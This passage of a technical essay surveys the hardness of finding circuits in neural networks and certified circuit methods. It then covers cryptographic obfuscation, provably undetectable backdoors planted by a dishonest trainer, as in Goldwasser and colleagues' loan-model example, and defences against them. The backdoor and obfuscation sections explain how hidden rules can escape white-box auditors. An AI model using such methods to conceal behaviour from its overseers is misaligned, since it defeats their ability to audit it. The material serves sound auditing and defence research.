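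A sufficient circuit is *minimum* if no other sufficient circuit has fewer neurons, and *minimal* if it contains no smaller sufficient circuit. In the toy network, {v₁} is minimum, and {v₂, v₄} is minimal but not minimum. Finding a minimum circuit is NP-hard, and so is finding a minimal circuit with at most *k* neurons. Adolfi and colleagues leave open whether it is hard to find a minimal circuit of any size, even for one input. This question matters because interpretability researchers would often be content with such a circuit.

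### Why small circuits in shallow networks are still hard to find

One of the proofs is a reduction from clique, the search for *k* dots in a graph that are all joined to each other by lines. The proof turns the graph into a network with one input neuron, one neuron per dot, one per line and one output neuron. Each dot neuron copies the input. A line neuron outputs 1 if the neurons for both its dots output 1, and 0 otherwise. The output neuron returns 1 if at least *k*(*k* − 1)/2 line neurons are on, which is the number of lines needed to join *k* dots to each other.

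On input 1, every line neuron is on, and the network outputs 1 if the graph has enough lines. Suppose we want a circuit with the same output and at most *k*(*k* − 1)/2 + *k* + 2 neurons, which is 45 + 10 + 2 = 57 for *k* = 10. The circuit must keep the input neuron, the output neuron and 45 line neurons, which leaves room for only ten dot neurons. Those ten dots must include both ends of all 45 lines, which is possible only if they are all joined to each other.

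The auditor in this example has only one input to consider, and she can read the value of every neuron from a single run. The difficulty comes entirely from choosing the neurons, whereas the explanation queries were hard because there were many ways to fill in the free features.

The network in the proof has four layers, one input and one output, and all its non-zero weights are 1, so the search stays hard even when the network is shallow and its weights are small. Looking only for small circuits does not help either, because the size of the circuit depends only on *k*, and clique, unlike vertex cover, probably stays hard when *k* is small. A problem at least as hard as clique in this sense is called *W[1]-hard*. Adolfi and colleagues prove that finding a sufficient circuit is W[1]-hard even when twelve quantities are all small at once, including the depth of the network, its largest weight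 and the size of the circuit. They prove similar results for most of the other queries, with somewhat shorter lists of quantities. For clamping, the network needs only one hidden layer. Limiting the total number of neurons, or depth and width together, does help, but only because one can then try every subset.

For the global sufficient circuit query, as for the smallest sufficient reason query, checking each guess is itself hard. The proof uses a formula that is true for every setting of its variables and is made of many short terms joined by "or". Deciding whether *k* of the terms are enough to keep the formula always true is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, and a network can contain a pair of neurons for each term.

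The difference between NP and Σ₂ᵖ matters in practice because an NP-complete query can be translated efficiently into a logic formula and given to a satisfiability solver, a program that often handles large formulas well despite the problem's worst-case hardness. Adolfi and colleagues suggest doing this for the local queries. No such efficient translation exists for global sufficient circuits unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

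### Approximate answers and easier queries

An auditor might accept a circuit slightly larger than necessary. For sufficient circuits, Adolfi and colleagues prove that polynomial-time methods cannot guarantee to come arbitrarily close to the minimum size, unless P = NP. Their proof uses networks built from vertex cover, and if every vertex in the graph has an edge, the whole network has less than twice as many neurons as its smallest sufficient circuit. The proof therefore does not exclude a method that always comes within a factor of two. For ablation, clamping and necessary circuits, the results show that no polynomial-time method can guarantee any constant factor, under standard assumptions.

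They also show that, under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm solves the hard optimisation problems with high probability on every instance, or gets all but a small number of instances right. Neither result is about typical trained networks.

Some weaker queries are easy, such as finding a *quasi-minimal* circuit for a given input. This is a sufficient circuit with at least one known *breaking point*, a neuron whose removal changes the output. The full network gives the right output and an empty network does not, so if the neurons are removed one at a time, in any order, at some step removing a single neuron breaks a working circuit. A binary search finds such a step with about seven tests for 100 neurons.

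Suppose one removes the toy network's components in order from v₆ to v₁. The circuits {v₁, v₂, v₃} and {v₁} both work, but {v₁, v₂} does not. A binary search may stop at {v₁, v₂, v₃}, with v₃ as the breaking point, even though v₁ alone is enough. The guarantee covers only v₃, so it does not show how many of the other neurons are superfluous.

Similar methods find quasi-minimal circuits for patching. It is also easy to list the neurons that are active above some threshold on every photograph of a dog in a collection and below it on every other photograph. Robustness is tractable when the set of suspect neurons is small. A set of 20 has about a million subsets to remove, however large the rest of the network is. The published discussion extends this result to the global version, but the table of results also requires the number of input neurons to be small. The complexity of finding quasi-minimal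 circuits that work on all inputs is unknown.

### Which circuit methods the theorems describe

The sufficient circuit query requires the circuit to give exactly the same yes/no answer as the network when every other neuron is removed. Most published methods instead compare continuous outputs, such as the difference between the scores of two possible next words, and accept a small deviation. Many also set the other components to their average values rather than removing them. The patching query covers values copied from another run, but not averages. Adolfi and colleagues mention tolerance in the output as a direction for future work, so how much easier it makes finding a circuit is an open question.

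These results also cover fewer kinds of components than researchers now study. Transformers contain multilayer perceptrons, so the results apply to the search for individual neurons inside a language model. They do not directly apply to searches over attention heads, connections, or features extracted with a second network such as a sparse autoencoder.

Trained networks may also have structure that makes good circuits easy to find. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the evidence is against it, because existing methods often return circuits that are unfaithful or inconsistent with each other. I would not put much weight on this evidence.

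A poor search method would give the same bad results on an easy problem.

Adolfi and colleagues also connect the gap between local and global queries with *interpretability illusions*, circuits that seem faithful on a test set but fail on other inputs. In the toy network, {v₄} is such a circuit if x₁ is 0 in every test. Even a perfect solver for the local query could return {v₄}, because it correctly answers that query. The illusion comes from testing on too few inputs, though complexity explains why researchers rarely attempt the global query.

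### What fast heuristics give up

ACDC, which Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, automated a search that researchers had mostly done by hand. It tests the network's components one at a time and removes each one whose removal has a small enough effect on the behaviour, so the number of tests grows in proportion to the number of components. Adolfi and colleagues argue that because ACDC runs in polynomial time, it is unlikely to solve the problems they prove hard, and that it succeeds because it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. A later method, EAP-IG, uses gradients to score all the connections instead of testing each removal separately, then keeps the highest-scoring fraction. Neither method guarantees that the circuit it finds is the smallest, or that it works on inputs outside the researcher's examples.

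Hadad and colleagues restore part of the second guarantee with a neural network verifier. They use it to try to prove that the network and a candidate circuit, given the same input, produce outputs within a set tolerance of each other everywhere in a small neighbourhood of the given examples. Their greedy search removes a component only if this proof succeeds. They compared it with the same search using sampled inputs, on small image classifiers of the kind used in the verifier developers' annual competition. The figures are averages over 100 batches of images, with one circuit per batch.

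| Images | Components | Circuit size, sampled | Circuit size, certified | Sampled circuits that hold throughout the neighbourhood | Time per certified circuit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Neurons | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Filters | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | Filters | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
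| Runway images (TaxiNet) | Filters | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

The sampled search took less than half a second in each case. Its circuits were only slightly smaller than the certified ones, yet most of them failed somewhere close to the examples used to find them. The certified circuits hold throughout the neighbourhood by construction, but they may fail further away.

Similarly, a circuit that works when the removed components are set to zero may fail when they take other values. Hadad and colleagues therefore also certify circuits against every combination of values that the removed components can take as the input varies within a region. This took between 3 and 90 minutes per circuit. Of the circuits found by setting the removed components to zero or to their averages, between 33% and 63% passed the same check.

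Their guarantees about size depend on whether adding components can break a working circuit. In the toy network it can, since {v₁} works and {v₁, v₂} does not. A greedy search there can get stuck at {v₁, v₂, v₃}, where removing any single component breaks the circuit but removing v₂ and v₃ together does not. If adding components never breaks a working circuit, the greedy search always ends at a minimal one. Hadad and colleagues show that adding components is safe in this sense when the circuit is certified against both kinds of change, the region for the removed components includes the region for the inputs, and any mixture of reachable activations is itself reachable. The last condition is strong, because the activations of different neurons normally vary together.

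Under the same assumption they can sometimes identify the minimum circuit. A *blocking set* is a set of components whose removal breaks the full network, so every working circuit must contain at least one of its members. They find the blocking sets of up to three components and compute the smallest collection of components that includes a member of each. No working circuit can be smaller than this collection. In some runs the greedy circuit was the same size, so it was minimum, and in others the verifier certified the collection itself as a working circuit. Computing the collection is NP-hard in general, but existing solvers could do it for these networks. That is some evidence that the worst case is not typical, though only for small networks. With 100 components there are 166,750 sets of up to three, and each may need a call to the verifier.

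In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) give a different kind of guarantee, and for larger models, including the image classifier ResNet-101 and the language model GPT-2 Small, which has about 124 million weights. They address the problem that a circuit can change when a researcher swaps a few of the examples that define the behaviour. They delete examples at random, run an existing discovery method on the rest, and repeat this many times. They certify a component as in the circuit if the method includes it in more than a share τ of the runs, and as out if the method excludes it that often. Otherwise they leave it undecided and drop it from the circuit.

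With high confidence, every certified decision stays the same after any *r* insertions, deletions or substitutions of examples, where

*r* = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log *p*⌋

and *p* is the probability of deleting each example. With *p* = 0.9 and τ = 0.95, *r* is 5. The deletions have to be severe. If *p* is one half, *r* is 0 for every allowed τ, and a guarantee against five edits requires deleting more than 87% of the examples on average.

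This guarantee doesn't ensure that a circuit is faithful or small, since a method that always returned the same useless circuit would satisfy it. The evidence that certified circuits are better than uncertified ones comes from experiments. On images that differ from the original examples, certified circuits were up to 56% more accurate with up to 41% fewer neurons. On language tasks, such as working out which of two people a sentence refers to, they matched or exceeded the accuracy of uncertified circuits with up to 80% fewer connections. A certified circuit for "African crocodile" kept neurons that respond to teeth and dropped one that responds to birds, presumably because birds appeared in only some of the photographs.

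### When several circuits fit equally well

Apart from the difficulty of finding a circuit, there may be several, and the definition gives no basis for choosing between them. The toy network has five minimal circuits: {v₁}, and the four pairs that combine v₂ or v₃ with v₄ or v₅. The circuit {v₁} passes x₂ straight through, while each pair computes x₁, mixes it with x₂ and then cancels it out. If x₁ recorded an applicant's sex, an auditor shown {v₁} would conclude that the model ignores it, while one shown {v₂, v₄} would conclude that the model computes with it.

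In trained networks, too, more than one explanation can fit the same behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained small multilayer networks on Boolean functions and enumerated the candidate explanations, using both of the usual research strategies. When they isolated circuits and then interpreted them, they found several circuits that reproduced the same behaviour and several interpretations of a single circuit. When they started from candidate algorithms and looked for them in the network's activations, several different algorithms matched the same network, and one algorithm could match in more than one place.

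More computing time does not remove this problem, which occurs even in networks small enough to search completely. A computer can test all 64 subsets of the toy network in an instant, and 16 of them are working circuits. Verification can't narrow these down, since all 16 agree with the network on every input. Certifying stability makes one discovery method return the same circuit more reliably, but another method may just as reliably return a different one.

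A stricter definition can shorten the list. Asking for the minimum circuit leaves only {v₁} in the toy network. But if a network contains two identical paths and outputs 1 when either is on, each path is a minimum circuit. The smallest circuit may also leave out components that affect the full network. In the full toy network, removing v₂ changes the output whenever x₁ is 1, and an ablation test would mark five of the six components as important. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets people predict and control the model. That may be enough for someone editing a behaviour, but an auditor who has to report whether a model uses an applicant's sex needs to define "uses" before searching.

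Adolfi and colleagues point out that a network with many circuits for the same behaviour may be easier to search but also offers more competing explanations. An auditor who wants to disable the behaviour can avoid choosing among them by looking for a set of components that includes at least one from every sufficient circuit. In the toy network, the smallest such sets have three components, for example {v₁, v₂, v₃}. More computing time does help with this problem, called the necessary circuit query, but it is NP-hard even for a single input.

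## Can a backdoor be hidden from an auditor who sees every weight?

Explanation queries and circuit discovery are hard even when nobody has designed the network to resist auditing. A trainer who wants to hide a backdoor can also choose the weights to make auditing harder. Cryptographers have long studied how much a programmer can hide from someone who has the complete code, which is an older form of this problem. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman imagined a "one-way compiler" that would turn readable code into equivalent code that nobody could understand.

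### Ideal obfuscation and why no compiler achieves it

A *program obfuscator* is a compiler of this kind. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, first presented in 2001, gave an ideal definition. The obfuscated program must compute the same function as the original and be at most polynomially larger. It must also be a *virtual black box*, which means that whatever someone can efficiently work out from the code, she could also have worked out efficiently by running it on inputs of her choice. Formally, for every efficient algorithm *A* that reads the obfuscated code O(C) of a Boolean circuit C and answers yes or no, there is an efficient algorithm *S* that can only run C and satisfies

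|Pr[*A*(O(C)) = 1] − Pr[*S*ᶜ = 1]| ≤ ε(|C|).

Here |C| is the size of the Boolean circuit, *S*ᶜ means that *S* can submit inputs to C, and ε is *negligible*, meaning it eventually falls below 1/p for every positive polynomial p. If such a compiler existed for networks, white-box access to its output would help an auditor no more than black-box access.

Barak and colleagues proved that no compiler achieves this for every program. The proof uses two programs that share two secret strings, α and β, each made of *k* random bits. The first program, C, returns β when given α, and a string of zeros when given anything else. The second, D, takes another program's code as input, runs that program on α, and returns 1 if the result is β and 0 otherwise.

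Someone who can only run C and D will almost certainly see nothing but zeros, so they can't tell C from a program Z that returns zeros on every input. Each attempt has a 2⁻ᵏ chance of producing a nonzero output. For *k* = 128, a billion attempts per second for a year would have about a 1 in 10²² chance of producing one. Someone who holds the code can tell C from Z in one step by running D on that code, because D returns 1 for C and almost always 0 for Z. Obfuscation can't prevent this, because the obfuscated C still has to return β on α.

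Barak and colleagues combine two programs into one by adding an input bit that selects which of them runs. Anyone who holds the obfuscated combination can set that bit each way to obtain both halves, then run one on the other. This is harder with Boolean circuits, because their inputs have a fixed length and the obfuscated code of one half may be too long to fit into the other. The proof solves this problem with a tool that exists if one-way functions do. It still needs no unproven assumption, because an efficient obfuscator would itself imply that one-way functions exist.

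A stronger version of the result uses functions whose original source code can be recovered from *any* program that computes them, although someone who can only run the program cannot guess one particular bit of that code better than chance. Even an obfuscator with unlimited computing time fails on these functions. Under assumptions such as the hardness of factoring, some of them can be computed by constant-depth Boolean circuits made of threshold gates. A threshold gate is a perceptron, so these circuits are shallow neural networks that nobody can obfuscate in the ideal sense.

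This result is mildly good news for auditors because it proves that they can learn more from having a network's weights than from only running it. But the proof covers only specially designed functions, and Barak and colleagues call their counterexample "somewhat contrived". They add that it may still be possible to make programs unintelligible in other, precisely defined ways.

### Indistinguishability obfuscation

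One of the weaker definitions they suggested has become central to cryptography. An *indistinguishability obfuscator* is a compiler that, given any two programs of the same size that compute the same function, produces outputs that no efficient algorithm can tell apart. *Indistinguishability obfuscation* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2022) explains the idea with polynomials. For example, (x + y)² − (x − y)² and 4xy are the same polynomial written in two ways. Expanding both into a standard form hides which one somebody started from, but for polynomials in many variables the standard form can be exponentially long. An indistinguishability obfuscator instead produces a random rewriting, which works almost as well because nobody with limited computing time can tell which expression it came from.

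The definition guarantees that the output reveals no more than any other program of the same size that computes the same function. Suppose a program Q has the same size and function as P and hides a certain fact well. Anyone who has Q can obfuscate it, and the result will look just like an obfuscation of P. So if the obfuscated P revealed the fact, Q would have revealed it too. The definition does not require the output to be hard to read. A compiler with unlimited time could return the smallest equivalent program, which satisfies the definition and may be the clearest version there is.

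For years nobody knew whether such a compiler could exist. The first mathematical candidate appeared in 2013, and many successors fell to attacks or relied on assumptions that researchers had invented for the purpose. Programmers did no better with informal methods: in a 2021 contest, attackers broke all 97 submitted obfuscations before it ended. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, gave the first construction from well-studied problems. It needed four assumptions, and their 2022 survey needs only three:

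- Solving linear equations modulo a large prime is hard when a small random share of the equations contain errors (*learning parity with noise*).
- Some function stretches a short random string into a polynomially longer one that looks random, although each output bit depends on only a constant number of input bits.
- In certain elliptic-curve groups, a particular combination of secret exponents looks random even to someone who sees related values (the *decision linear* assumption).

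Each assumption must hold in a strong form, with an efficient attacker's advantage smaller than the usual definition of "negligible" requires. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Bilinear Maps and LPN Variants* (Ragavan, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2024) later replaced the second assumption with another variant of learning parity with noise.

These constructions depend on groups that a quantum computer could break in polynomial time. It is still unknown whether any indistinguishability obfuscator can withstand quantum attacks. *Obfuscating Pseudorandom Functions is Post-Quantum Complete* (Branco, Jain and Srinivasan, 2025) reports that all current lattice-based candidates need new assumptions, many of which other researchers have already refuted. The amount of computation required is another obstacle. *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) proposes a scheme that needs less computation,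 but describes the technique in general as "far from practical". I don't expect anyone to obfuscate a large commercial network this way soon.

### What obfuscation would hide in a network

The theory still applies to networks in principle, because a network can implement any Boolean circuit, and a network with fixed numerical precision is itself a Boolean circuit. A trainer could therefore convert a network into a Boolean circuit, obfuscate it, and convert the result back into a network. The conversions are public and efficient, so they do not change what the obfuscation hides. An auditor who saw every weight of the final network still could not tell which of several equivalent networks the trainer had started from.

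In the six-component toy example from the previous section, suppose that one trainer's network simply copies x₂, while another's also computes the applicant's sex and cancels it out. If both were padded to the same size and obfuscated, they would look alike, and the auditor could not tell from the weights whether sex enters the computation anywhere. But the two networks treat every applicant identically, so this would not matter if she only cares about decisions.

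Obfuscation of this kind hides how a network computes a function without changing the function. Nappa (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Endogenous Interpretation*, a working paper on ordinary program code. Obfuscation can destroy the names, data types and design choices that reveal a programmer's intentions, but it cannot remove anything the program needs to reproduce its behaviour.

A clean network and a backdoored one give different outputs on the backdoor's triggers, so they do not compute the same function. The definition of indistinguishability obfuscation guarantees only that programs computing the same function are hard to tell apart once obfuscated. By itself, it therefore gives no guarantee for these two networks. Goldwasser and colleagues consider obfuscation as a way to hide a backdoor and conclude that this guarantee is too weak.

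An obfuscated network would presumably look nothing like the result of ordinary training, so an auditor who expects a normally trained network could reject it for that reason alone. Goldwasser and colleagues make this point about a 2021 construction by Moitra, Mossel and Sandon, in which a trainer produces a model that fits its training data perfectly and mislabels everything else. No efficient observer can distinguish this model from one that generalises well, but both are obfuscated programs that no normal training method would return.

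### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser and colleagues took on the harder task of hiding a backdoor in a model that looks normally trained. In their example, a bank hires an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. It then sells customers a service that tells them which few digits of their application to change, perhaps the last digits of the loan amount, so that the bank's model approves the loan.

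Their definition of a backdoor has two parts: a dishonest training procedure that returns a model and a key, and a procedure that uses the key to change an input slightly so that the model's output flips. The key holder can flip the output on practically any input, whereas some backdoors are rules that affect only a few unusual inputs.

A backdoor is *undetectable* with respect to a given honest training procedure if, for every efficient detector *A*, the difference

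|Pr[*A*(honest model) = 1] − Pr[*A*(backdoored model) = 1]|

is negligible. The probabilities include the randomness of training. The backdoor is *black-box undetectable* if this holds for every efficient detector with black-box access, and *white-box undetectable* if it holds for every efficient detector with white-box access. There is also a weaker variant for detectors that see only summary statistics, such as accuracy on test data.

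If honest training gives accurate models, an undetectable backdoored model must also be accurate, since measuring its accuracy would otherwise expose it. Triggers must also be extremely rare among ordinary inputs. Earlier papers often called a backdoor undetectable because existing detectors had missed it, and then someone would build a better detector. The definition by Goldwasser and colleagues covers every efficient detector, including those not yet invented.

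They prove three main results of this type.

| Auditor's access | Models | Assumption | What a successful detector could do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black-box | Any | One-way functions exist | Forge a digital signature |
| White-box | One hidden layer of random cosine units | Certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case, even for quantum computers | Solve those lattice problems, with a quantum computer |
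| White-box | One hidden layer of random ReLU units | The planted clique problem is hard on average | Solve planted clique |

### The black-box theorem

A digital signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. Signature schemes exist if one-way functions do. In the first construction, only inputs that carry a valid signature trigger the hidden rule. On every other input, the backdoored model gives the same output as the original.

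To tell the two models apart, an auditor with only black-box access must find an input on which their outputs differ. Any such input contains a valid signature, so she would have to forge one without the secret key, which signature schemes are designed to prevent. Detecting the backdoor through queries is therefore infeasible if forging signatures is infeasible. The theorem applies to every training procedure because the argument does not depend on what the rest of the model does.

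White-box access would only partly help the auditor. Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the signature check from someone who reads the weights, and they acknowledge that she may recognise it. She still couldn't find a trigger, because that would require forging a signature. An auditor could therefore have good evidence that a model contains a hidden rule but no input that demonstrates it, which would make it harder to refute a trainer who denied it.

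The construction is also *non-replicable*, meaning that seeing many inputs before and after the key holder changed them does not help anyone produce new triggers.

### The white-box theorems

The second theorem is about a training method called *random Fourier features*, which Rahimi and Recht introduced in 2007. The network has a single hidden layer and computes

sign(Σ *w*ᵢ cos(2π(*g*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ))).

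The random vectors *g*ᵢ and the shifts *b*ᵢ stay fixed, and training sets only the output weights *w*ᵢ. The dishonest trainer runs this method on the client's training data exactly as prescribed, except that it replaces the hidden layer's random numbers with numbers that only look random.

A detector is unlikely to exist, because anyone who had one could also tell truly random numbers from numbers doctored in this way. Given a batch of unknown origin, they could use it as a hidden layer, carry out the rest of the training honestly, and run the detector on the finished network. The rest of the training is efficient and is the same in both cases, so the detector's answer would also reveal which kind of numbers they were given. But Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang showed in 2021 that telling apart distributions of this kind is as hard as finding approximately short vectors in an arbitrary lattice.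 Much of the cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers depends on this problem being hard.

Worst-case hardness normally doesn't imply that randomly generated instances are hard, but lattice problems are an exception. A method that could recognise the doctored numbers in randomly generated cases would also solve the hardest instances of the lattice problem. A worst-case assumption is therefore enough to support a claim about models produced by randomised training.

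The guarantee holds even if the auditor also has the training data and all the random numbers the trainer used. Standard detectors that look for unusual statistical patterns inside a model will miss this backdoor unless they also solve the lattice problem.

For ReLU networks, the assumption is that the *planted clique* problem is hard. In a graph with a million dots, where a coin toss decides whether each pair is joined, the largest group of dots that are all joined to each other will probably have fewer than 40 members. If someone secretly joins every pair in a group of 200, nobody knows an efficient way to find that group, or even to tell that it was planted. The backdoor relies on a statistical problem called sparse principal component analysis, which Berthet and Rigollet linked to planted clique in 2013. This assumption gives less protection than the one about lattices, because a known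 method solves planted clique in time that grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential.

Unlike the signature-based backdoor, both white-box backdoors have the weakness that anyone who sees one altered input next to its original can work out how to alter all the others. If the bank in the example obtained both versions of a single customer's application, it would have the key. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor in a natural training procedure can be both white-box undetectable and non-replicable.

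### What the logic supports

The proofs show that an efficient detector for these backdoors would lead to an efficient solution of a problem that researchers believe to be hard. A fast lattice algorithm would remove the guarantee that the backdoors are hard to detect, but it wouldn't necessarily make them easy to detect. The proofs also imply nothing about model classes they don't cover, so the lack of a theorem for a 50-layer network, for example, is no evidence that backdoors in it are easy or hard to find.

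The guarantees are also asymptotic, so they can be weak for small inputs. In the lattice theorem, a trigger need only change a tiny fraction of the input features, but the lattice problem behind the proof has about as many dimensions as there are changed features. If a trigger alters ten features out of 10,000, the proof relies on a ten-dimensional lattice problem, which any laptop can solve. Practical lattice cryptography typically uses several hundred dimensions. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 input values, so an attacker could alter several hundred and leave most of the image untouched. A loan application with a few dozen numerical fields is too small for the theorem to meaningfully protect a backdoor from detection, even though loans are the running example.

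Within their scope, the white-box theorems also limit what can be certified about honestly trained models. An efficient robustness certifier would examine a finished network and approve it only if no small change to an ordinary input could flip the output. It must never approve a backdoored model, because a small change can flip the output on nearly every input to such a model. If it regularly approved honest models, it could therefore be used to detect backdoors, which the theorems rule out. So an efficient certifier that never wrongly approves a model must refuse to approve almost all honestly trained models, even if they are perfectly robust. Goldwasser and colleagues draw a similar conclusion and call undetectable backdoors a significant obstacle to certifying robustness.

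This result goes well beyond the NP-hardness results for verification, which only guarantee that some networks are hard to verify. Here the certifier fails on nearly every model that a specific, honest training method produces. Even counting proofs that rely on an assumption, this is one of the few showing that typical outputs of a training procedure are hard to audit. An auditor can't separate the good models of this type from the bad ones, though she can still protect the bank by rejecting them all.

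### A dishonest trainer and a layer of noise

The white-box theorems cover a narrow class of models in which the hidden layer keeps its random initial weights, whereas gradient descent normally adjusts every layer. The proofs depend on this because they compare the doctored weights with purely random ones. Goldwasser and colleagues call the construction a proof of concept and ask whether a backdoor planted in the initial weights could survive normal training. Later researchers have proposed extensions to deeper networks and to language models, under further assumptions.

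The theorems also apply only when the trainer wants to deceive. The lattice-based backdoor does not arise by accident, since the doctored numbers must come from a special distribution built around a secret key. Unlike the bank, an honest developer who worries about what her own model has learned does not face this threat.

Goldwasser and colleagues point out that checking the training isn't enough to stop a trainer who tampers only with the random numbers. Cryptographers have developed methods that let someone prove he has run a computation correctly, without the client having to repeat it. The bank could demand such a proof that the company ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. But a dishonest trainer could supply a valid proof, because he did run the agreed algorithm. Publishing his random numbers would not expose him either, because they look random.

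The client therefore needs assurance that the random numbers were drawn properly, and Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three ways to get it. The client can supply the numbers herself, the trainer can somehow prove that he drew them properly, or several servers can generate them jointly with a protocol that works if at least one server is honest. If both the training randomness and the computation are verified, the trainer can no longer choose the hidden layer, and both white-box constructions fail.

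This remedy requires a proof that takes considerably more work to produce than the training itself. It also only suits clients who know exactly which algorithm they want and just need someone else's computers. A client who hires a company for its expertise leaves the choice of algorithm to the company. Goldwasser and colleagues describe that case as considerably harder and leave it for future work. Verified randomness also blocks only one route by which a hidden rule can enter a model, and it would not stop someone who had tampered with the training data beforehand.

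### Does it follow that interpretability is impossible?

Goldwasser and colleagues write that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible", so anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted party must assume that it may contain one. This is reasonable advice for the bank, but the general claim needs the qualifications above, because for most kinds of model the paper proves only that black-box detection is infeasible.

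People sometimes go further and conclude that interpretability itself is impossible. They argue that a trainer can hide a rule from every efficient method of reading the weights, and that any method that really understood networks would find the rule, so no efficient method can understand them. This argument is correct for random-feature models if "understanding" a network includes being able to tell whether a small change to an input could flip its output.

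The argument fails when it extends the result from these models to networks in general. Interpretability researchers mostly study the structure that training creates in the hidden layers, such as units that respond to a particular kind of object. The hidden layer of a random-feature model has no such structure, because its weights are random noise even when the trainer is honest. The backdoor is undetectable because the doctored weights look like that noise. These proofs don't show whether a dishonest trainer could hide a backdoor equally well in weights that gradient descent has shaped.

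The argument also overlooks uses of interpretability other than ruling out hidden rules. Suppose a tool reports which features matter most in a model's ordinary decisions, and an efficient test on fresh data can check the report's accuracy. If the tool usually passes this test on honest models, it must pass about as often on backdoored ones, because otherwise the tool and test together could be used to detect backdoors. The bank could therefore learn correctly that its model relies mainly on income and existing debt, even if the model has a backdoor, but it could not learn from the weights whether a carefully chosen change to a few hundred input values would reverse a refusal.

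## What can a defender do about a backdoor that cannot be detected?

A bank that cannot tell whether its loan model contains a backdoor may still be able to protect itself. It could check incoming applications for triggers, or process the model's answers so that a hidden rule no longer affects them. It could also search for inputs that make the model misbehave, without examining the model's internals, and filter its inputs and outputs. The undetectability theorems apply to someone who must judge the model without being shown a trigger, so they do not rule out the first two defenses. They do limit the search for inputs, because no efficient search through queries can be expected to find a trigger for the signature-based backdoor.

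### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a defender who checks one input at a time. It defines her task as a game about a class of functions that take *n* bits and return 0 or 1, such as all decision trees up to a certain size.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's strategy, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function *f* from the class.
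2. Chance draws the trigger *t* from that distribution.
3. The attacker sees *t* and chooses a backdoored function *g* from the class. It must differ from *f* on *t*, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender gets *f* with a fresh random input, or *g* with the trigger. She has white-box access to the function she gets and can use it to label random inputs. She must then accept or reject.

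The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. Guessing wins half the time. In the bank's case, *g* would be the model the company delivered and *t* would be a prepared application. The bank never sees *f*, so it can't compare *g* with *f*.

The trigger has to be random because otherwise the attacker could swap the roles of *f* and *g*. Consider the functions that return 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all others, with inputs drawn uniformly. If the attacker could see *t* before choosing *f*, he could pick the *f* that returns 1 on *t* and a *g* that returns 1 on some other random input. Whichever way the coin lands, the defender would then hold a function that returns 1 at a single random input, along with an unrelated input, so she could only guess. Under the actual rules, the attacker commits to *f* before *t*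 is drawn, and *f* almost certainly returns 0 on *t*. So *g* has to return 1 there, and the defender nearly always wins by rejecting any input on which her function returns 1.

If the defender has unlimited computing time, her chances depend almost entirely on the *VC dimension* of the class, the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Her best strategy fails with probability on the order of the VC dimension times ε, the fraction of inputs the backdoor alters, capped at one half. For a VC dimension of 1,000 and a backdoor that alters one input in a million, this probability is one in a thousand, up to a constant factor.

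The defender predicts the suspect input's label from other inputs. She draws about 1/(5ε) random inputs, labels them with the function she holds, and applies a prediction method that Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth published in 1994. If the function is backdoored, some of these labels could be wrong, but the chance that a batch of this size contains any wrong label is at most one in five. She repeats the procedure with fresh batches and rejects the suspect input if most of the predictions disagree with the function's output. In the example, each batch has about 200,000 inputs, and the constants in the proof give a failure probability of at most about 1.5%.

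No strategy can do much better. Suppose the class can label some set of 1,000 inputs in every possible way, and the attacker uses only those inputs and labels them at random. If the attacker then flips one label, the labelling is still random, so no amount of computation can show which label was flipped.

### When the defender's time is limited

The 1994 prediction method takes exponential time. But some classes of functions are *efficiently learnable*, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm can find an accurate approximation of any function in the class from a polynomial number of labelled examples. For these classes, the defender can use the learning algorithm to make her predictions. The whole defence then runs in polynomial time as long as ε is below a certain polynomially small bound, so efficient learnability implies efficient defence. Only the original function *f* has to be learnable,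 because the defender is predicting the values of *f*, so the backdoored function can be arbitrarily complicated.

An efficiently defendable class need not be efficiently learnable, at least if programs can consult a shared random function. Christiano and colleagues use such a function to construct a class of 2ⁿ random-looking functions that no efficient algorithm can learn. Any two of them differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no permissible *g* to choose and the defender wins by default. They admit that this example is contrived and that they have no natural one, but they suggest Boolean circuits of logarithmic depth as a candidate.

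They prove that no efficient defence exists for polynomial-size Boolean circuits in general, assuming that indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions exist. Obfuscation alone is not enough, because *f* and *g* do not compute the same function. The proof therefore also uses a *puncturable pseudorandom function*, whose outputs look random to anyone without its secret key. The owner of the key can produce a punctured key, which computes the output for every input except one and reveals nothing about the missing output.

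The proof compares obfuscated versions of three programs:

- The original program computes the pseudorandom function with the full key.
- An intermediate program uses a key punctured at *t* and has the correct output for *t* stored in its code.
- The backdoored program uses the same punctured key but stores the opposite output for *t*.

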